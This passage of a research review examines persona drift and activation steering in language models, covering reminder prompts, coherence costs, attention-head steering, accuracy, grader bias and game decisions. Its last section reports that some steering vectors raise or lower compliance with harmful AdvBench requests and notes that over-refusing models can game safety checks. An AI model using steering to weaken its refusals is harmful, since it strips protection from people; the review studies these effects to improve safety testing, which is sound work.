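A much simpler alternative to steering is to remind the model of its persona from time to time. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested this in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with moderate or severe symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, the same four models rated 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, for a total score between 0 and 54.

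Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the symptoms had almost vanished by the end. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder:

- a two-sentence note telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt
- the complete persona prompt again
- an instruction written for the occasion by a separate model, which saw which symptoms had become too weak or too strong

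The program sent the first two kinds either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting point. It sent the third only when the score had moved too far. After each message had affected one reply, the program removed that message from the conversation.

| Reminder | Timing | Typical number | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
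| Short note | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short note | When needed | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When needed | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | When needed | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Sending them in response to drift was not reliably better than sending them on a fixed schedule, perhaps because the program could respond only after the character had drifted. The last column counts only the decline after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work. With specific instructions, the score still fell by nearly 8 points over the whole conversation, about 6 of them before the first correction. Starting the reminders earlier might have helped as much as improving their content.

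The 87 percent probably overstates how well the specific instructions worked. The separate model wrote them from the judges' ratings on the 18 symptoms, and the same judges then measured success on those symptoms. The other reminders did not have this advantage. A second questionnaire, or human readers who had never seen the first, would show whether the student had become more convincing or only displayed the listed symptoms more often.

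The reminders also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points over intervals without a reminder and by about half a point or not at all over intervals with one. The steep initial decline exaggerates this difference because it occurred in the intervals without a reminder, but the scores did rise and fall with the schedule.

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift in far longer conversations, though for the default assistant rather than an assigned character. They copied real sessions between people and a coding agent up to various points, then added a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" to each copy. A typical assistant says it has no preferences when asked this in a fresh chat, but it might answer "Python" after a long session. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text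 of equal length.

Researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 1,242 turns. In 17 of the models, the score for assistant-like behaviour differed from the control by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the difference. It varied just as widely among models added later, from 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 to almost nothing for GPT-6.

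Most of these models were reading a transcript that Claude had written, so their change in manner must have come from the text, without any steering or activations left over from writing it. This supports the idea that rereading can carry a manner forward on its own. Across all 57 sessions, the effect had appeared by the first measurement and then weakened slightly, rather than growing steadily with length. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space, which happened 169 times, made almost no difference.

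The size of the drift is much less certain than the differences between models. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Five different judges disagreed about whether the gap was even positive, and their combined estimate was about 1 percent of the scale. They agreed better on which models drifted more.

Ding and colleagues brought almost every model back by inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens. The exchange described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included an example of a short, plain answer. Unsurprisingly, a model that has just read this denies having a favourite language. In a separate test of whether models kept to a required output format, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked equally well. Any interruption may partly reset a model's manner, whether or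 not it mentions the persona.

Leins and colleagues had no such control, so some of the benefit of their short note could come from the interruption too. Some of steering's benefit could also come from interruption, and the mismatched vectors suggested for Persona-Evolve would test for that. Over 20 turns, a fair comparison would also need to give the prompted model a reminder before every reply, since steering acts on every reply. In Xenos and colleagues' test, the system prompt lost 20 points, but it was used without reminders.

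## Costs to accuracy, fluency and safety

In the 20-turn conversations, ordinary steering kept the concept present in about half of the replies, but the surrounding text became incoherent. Strong steering can also make a single answer incoherent, and a personality score may not reveal it. *Steering at the Source* shows this in two series of answers. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be humorous or defeatist, then added increasing amounts of the matching vector at layer 20, the layer that Feng and colleagues chose for the same model. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

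| α | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Defeatist: trait | Defeatist: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At α = 1.5, the humorous answer should explain recycling but instead lectures a plastic bottle about its ego and ends in fragments. It still scores 86.9 for humour, about the same as the readable answer at α = 0. Choosing α by trait score alone would mean using 2.5 for the defeatist persona, even though the answer at that strength barely makes sense.

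### Choosing a coefficient

To avoid this, researchers can plot each coefficient as a point, with trait strength on one axis and coherence on the other. They then set a minimum coherence and choose the coefficient that gives the strongest trait while meeting it. With a minimum of 80, the right coefficient for the defeatist series lies between 0 and 1. Coherence starts 9.5 points above the minimum and falls by 18.7 points over that interval, so linear interpolation gives α = 9.5/18.7, or about 0.51. The trait score there would be about 72. Heyman and Vandeputte also report trait scores at a coherence of 80. They search for coefficients that bring coherence close to 80, then interpolate between the nearest results on either side. They average over many answers because the scores for a single answer are noisy.

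The humorous series cannot meet this minimum, because the prompt alone lowers coherence to 78.3. The developer would have to accept a lower minimum or write a milder prompt.

Feng and colleagues don't report coherence scores alongside their dose-response scores, so we don't know how readable the answers were at α = 2, the strongest setting Persona-Flow allows.

Hoppe and colleagues instead measure text quality by perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict. This method needs no judge, but it can miss a collapse in coherence. In *Steering at the Source*, strengthening a trait in Qwen damaged coherence much faster than suppressing it did, yet perplexity worsened by similar amounts in both cases. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a long run of "like, like, like" is easy to predict.

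### Steering selected attention heads

*Steering at the Source* tries to reduce the damage by steering a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the trait vector *v* for the layer's output is also a sum of one vector *v*ᵢ per head. The researchers score each head by the dot product

*s*ᵢ = ⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*⟩

Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Their sum is (4, 0), and their scores are 12, 8 and −4. The first two heads produce the trait, and the third reduces it.

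In the real models, three heads in a single layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) stood out for almost every persona. Switching off the high-scoring heads in these and a few other layers made prompted personas much weaker, while switching off random heads in Qwen did not. Persona prompts therefore seem to depend partly on the same heads.

To compare places to steer, the researchers define *t*(*c*) as the highest trait score reached with a coherence of at least *c*. They then average it over all levels of coherence from 80 up to *c*ₘ, the highest level that every method reached:

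*S* = (1/(*c*ₘ − 80)) ∫ *t*(*c*) d*c*

The table gives *S* for three of the personas. The prompt asked for neutral behaviour, so the trait had to come from the vector.

| Where the vector acts | Humorous, Qwen | Defeatist, Llama | Making things up, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, end of the layer | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream, after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
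| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Selected and opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

Across six personas, each strengthened in one test and suppressed in another, the selected heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions in Llama occurred when the researchers strengthened evil, sycophancy and making things up. Harmful behaviour may depend on more of the model than a style of speech does.

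Feng and colleagues add their vectors to the residual stream, so they might get stronger traits at the same coherence by steering attention heads instead. But the six personas tested with head steering did not include any Big Five traits and were not combined. Several traits acting through the same three heads might interfere with each other more. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, which would make them harder to select.

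### Why general knowledge tests barely change

The coherence score in *Steering at the Source* doesn't measure accuracy, because the judge's instructions explicitly allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent. Feng and colleagues tested accuracy separately on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with Persona-Flow.

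| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 → 70 | 63 → 66 |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 66 → 67 | 52 → 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 → 64 | 53 → 53 |

These results are reassuring about the controller but provide little evidence about the effects of steering itself. On MMLU, the controller predicted coefficients near zero, which its threshold sets to exactly zero, so the model probably answered most questions without any steering. If 95 percent of the questions received no steering, a 20-point loss on the rest would lower the overall score by only 1 point.

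Feng and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' gains on TruthfulQA to the controller, which steered them toward greater dependability. But a full unit of the dependable vector had raised Qwen2.5-7B's dependable score by only 0.2 points. A 3-point gain on TruthfulQA's 817 questions is also only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference between two independent runs, which is about 2.4 points.

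MMLU scores may barely change even under constant, strong steering. In *Steering at the Source*, they changed by no more than 0.5 percent for every persona except the one that makes things up, even at strengths where ordinary answers had become incoherent. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, so errors can't accumulate over the course of the answer.

Marcus could answer a factual question wrongly during a crisis. If a customer asks whether the sauce contains peanuts while the controller is suppressing his conscientiousness, he still has to answer correctly. A better test would hold the coefficients at the values chosen for his worst moments and ask him factual questions about his menu and prices. Persona-Evolve's "information fidelity" can't replace this test because its judge has no facts to check.

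Requiring a minimum level of coherence only partly protects accuracy. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models by changing individual interpretable features and found a correlation of about 0.30 between an answer's coherence and its accuracy. The least coherent answers were right 30 to 35 percent of the time and the most coherent 70 to 90 percent. This correlation means coherence accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in accuracy, and many fluent answers were wrong.

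The damage also depends on the task. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that personas consistently improved instruction following but often hurt mathematics and complex reasoning. Low openness and low extraversion impaired reasoning in every type of model tested. Persona-Flow lowered extraversion for Elena, the public defender, whose job requires complex reasoning.

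### Short answers and grading

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, measured how steering affects the quality of models' answers to school tasks. They steered three models towards and away from seven traits: evil, apathetic, hallucinating (making things up), humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic. For each of ten science and English tasks for grades 8 to 10, each model wrote ten answers without steering and ten for each of the 14 steering directions. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

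The same models, with and without steering, then graded all 4,500 answers. The table shows the largest effects in both experiments.

| Model | Average change in answer quality, towards a trait | Most damaging trait | Most lenient grader | Harshest grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.172 | Humorous, −0.420 | +0.029 | −0.028 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.021 | Hallucinating, −0.063 | +0.023 | −0.030 |
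| gpt-oss-20b | Between the other two | Evil, −0.443 | +0.233 | −0.101 |

The average measures the size of each change, regardless of whether it was up or down. Of the 14 directions, 13 had a statistically significant effect on answer quality in Qwen3-4B, 7 in gpt-oss-20b and none in Qwen3-32B.

In Qwen3-4B, all seven opposite directions lowered quality too, and "serious" and "factual" were among the worst. A humorous answer might lose marks because jokes don't earn any, but steering a model towards facts shouldn't make its science answers worse, so much of the harm probably came from how strongly the model was steered. Wu and Henriksson found invented evidence, contradictions and leaked planning notes in the steered answers, which are worse problems than a change of tone.

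The experiments used α = 2 throughout, without rescaling the vectors or setting a minimum for coherence. The same coefficient may have steered one model much more strongly than another, so the table doesn't show that Qwen3-32B tolerates steering better at equal trait strength.

Performance fell more on English tasks than on science tasks. In Qwen3-4B, the average change was 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science. In Qwen3-32B, it was 0.105 and 0.010, which gives the elevenfold difference in the paper's abstract. That ratio is unreliable because its denominator is tiny and the model showed no significant effects. The fourfold difference in Qwen3-4B is better evidence that open-ended writing is more vulnerable. In-character dialogue is also open-ended, so science questions may understate the risk to it.

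Models steered towards evil or impolite personas generally graded more harshly, and those steered towards good or optimistic ones graded more leniently. The grader's persona affected scores 2.5 to 3 times as much in English as in science. Without any steering, Qwen3-4B gave the answers an average score of 0.760 and gpt-oss-20b gave the same answers 0.525, a difference about as large as the strongest steering effect.

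### When words and choices diverge

Steering may also change what a character says more than what it does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested this by extracting vectors for altruism and forgiveness from Qwen2.5-7B and having the steered model play economic games. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic or forgiving each reply was and separately extracted the decision, such as the number of dollars given.

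In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give to another player, steering shifted the model's words and choices in the same direction. The average gift rose from $15 without steering to as much as $55 at a steering coefficient of 3.

The altruism rating and the payment moved less evenly in the Apology Game, where the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. Between steering coefficients of 0 and 5, the rating tripled but the payment rose by only half. This is weak evidence of a gap between the two, because they are on different scales and the payment may have had less room to rise.

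The forgiveness results are more convincing, because ratings and choices sometimes moved in opposite directions. In the Trust Game, the model can send money to a partner. The amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The partner had kept everything last time. With stronger steering, the model talked more about rebuilding confidence but sent less money, often around $30, as a cautious first step. The judge rated these replies as more forgiving. The rating alone would not show that the partner received less, though cautious trust is arguably a kind of forgiveness.

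A dialogue test that scores only wording could make the same mistake. Suppose researchers steer Marcus towards forgiveness, and a supplier misses a delivery. He might say that everyone deserves a second chance, then halve his next order. A judge would probably still prefer this reply to an unsteered one for trait adherence. Researchers who include decisions should extract them and score them separately. Describing each decision in neutral words would help, because the rhetoric of the full reply may influence how a judge scores the decision.

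### Checking refusals

Steering can affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, steering it with each of the ten trait vectors at α = 1. Without steering, the model complied with 25.3 percent of the requests. The change under steering ranged from a decrease of 4.8 percentage points for the trait "consistent" to an increase of 4.5 for "inventive".

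Some of this range could be chance. If the researchers used all 520 requests in the set, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, and comparing ten traits makes a large chance difference more likely. The researchers also say that a trait's effect on safety is directly correlated with how strongly the model responds to its vector. Compliance did stay almost unchanged for traits whose vectors the model barely responded to. But across all ten traits, the correlation between the rise in the trait score and the change in compliance is only about 0.40, and without "careless" it is about 0.02, so a strong response to a vector doesn't show whether the model will become more or less compliant.

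*Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that personas with prosocial traits can become unsafe when researchers induce them by steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for conscientiousness pointed away from the direction for refusal more than any other trait's did. A safety test of the persona prompt therefore can't replace a test of the steered model.

General ability tests can't replace safety tests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that steering during fine-tuning hardly changed MMLU scores or coherence but did change refusals. Steering with a hallucination vector reduced compliance with harmful requests by 39 to 85 points across three models. A sycophancy vector caused small shifts, whose direction depended on the model and the safety test.

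The safety cost may be partly avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) trained a correction to the vectors that removed much of the harm to safety. General abilities mostly stayed within a few percentage points of their levels under ordinary steering.

A persona test should include a refusal check under the conditions in which the character will be used. Feng and colleagues tested one trait at a time at α = 1, but Persona-Flow can combine five traits at strengths up to 2. The check should use the trait combinations the controller produces, keep the persona prompt in place, and compare the steered and vanilla models on the same requests. It should also run at several points in a conversation, because *Persistent Personas?* found that refusals became more common as dialogues grew longer, even without steering. It should include harmless requests that sound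 dangerous, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.
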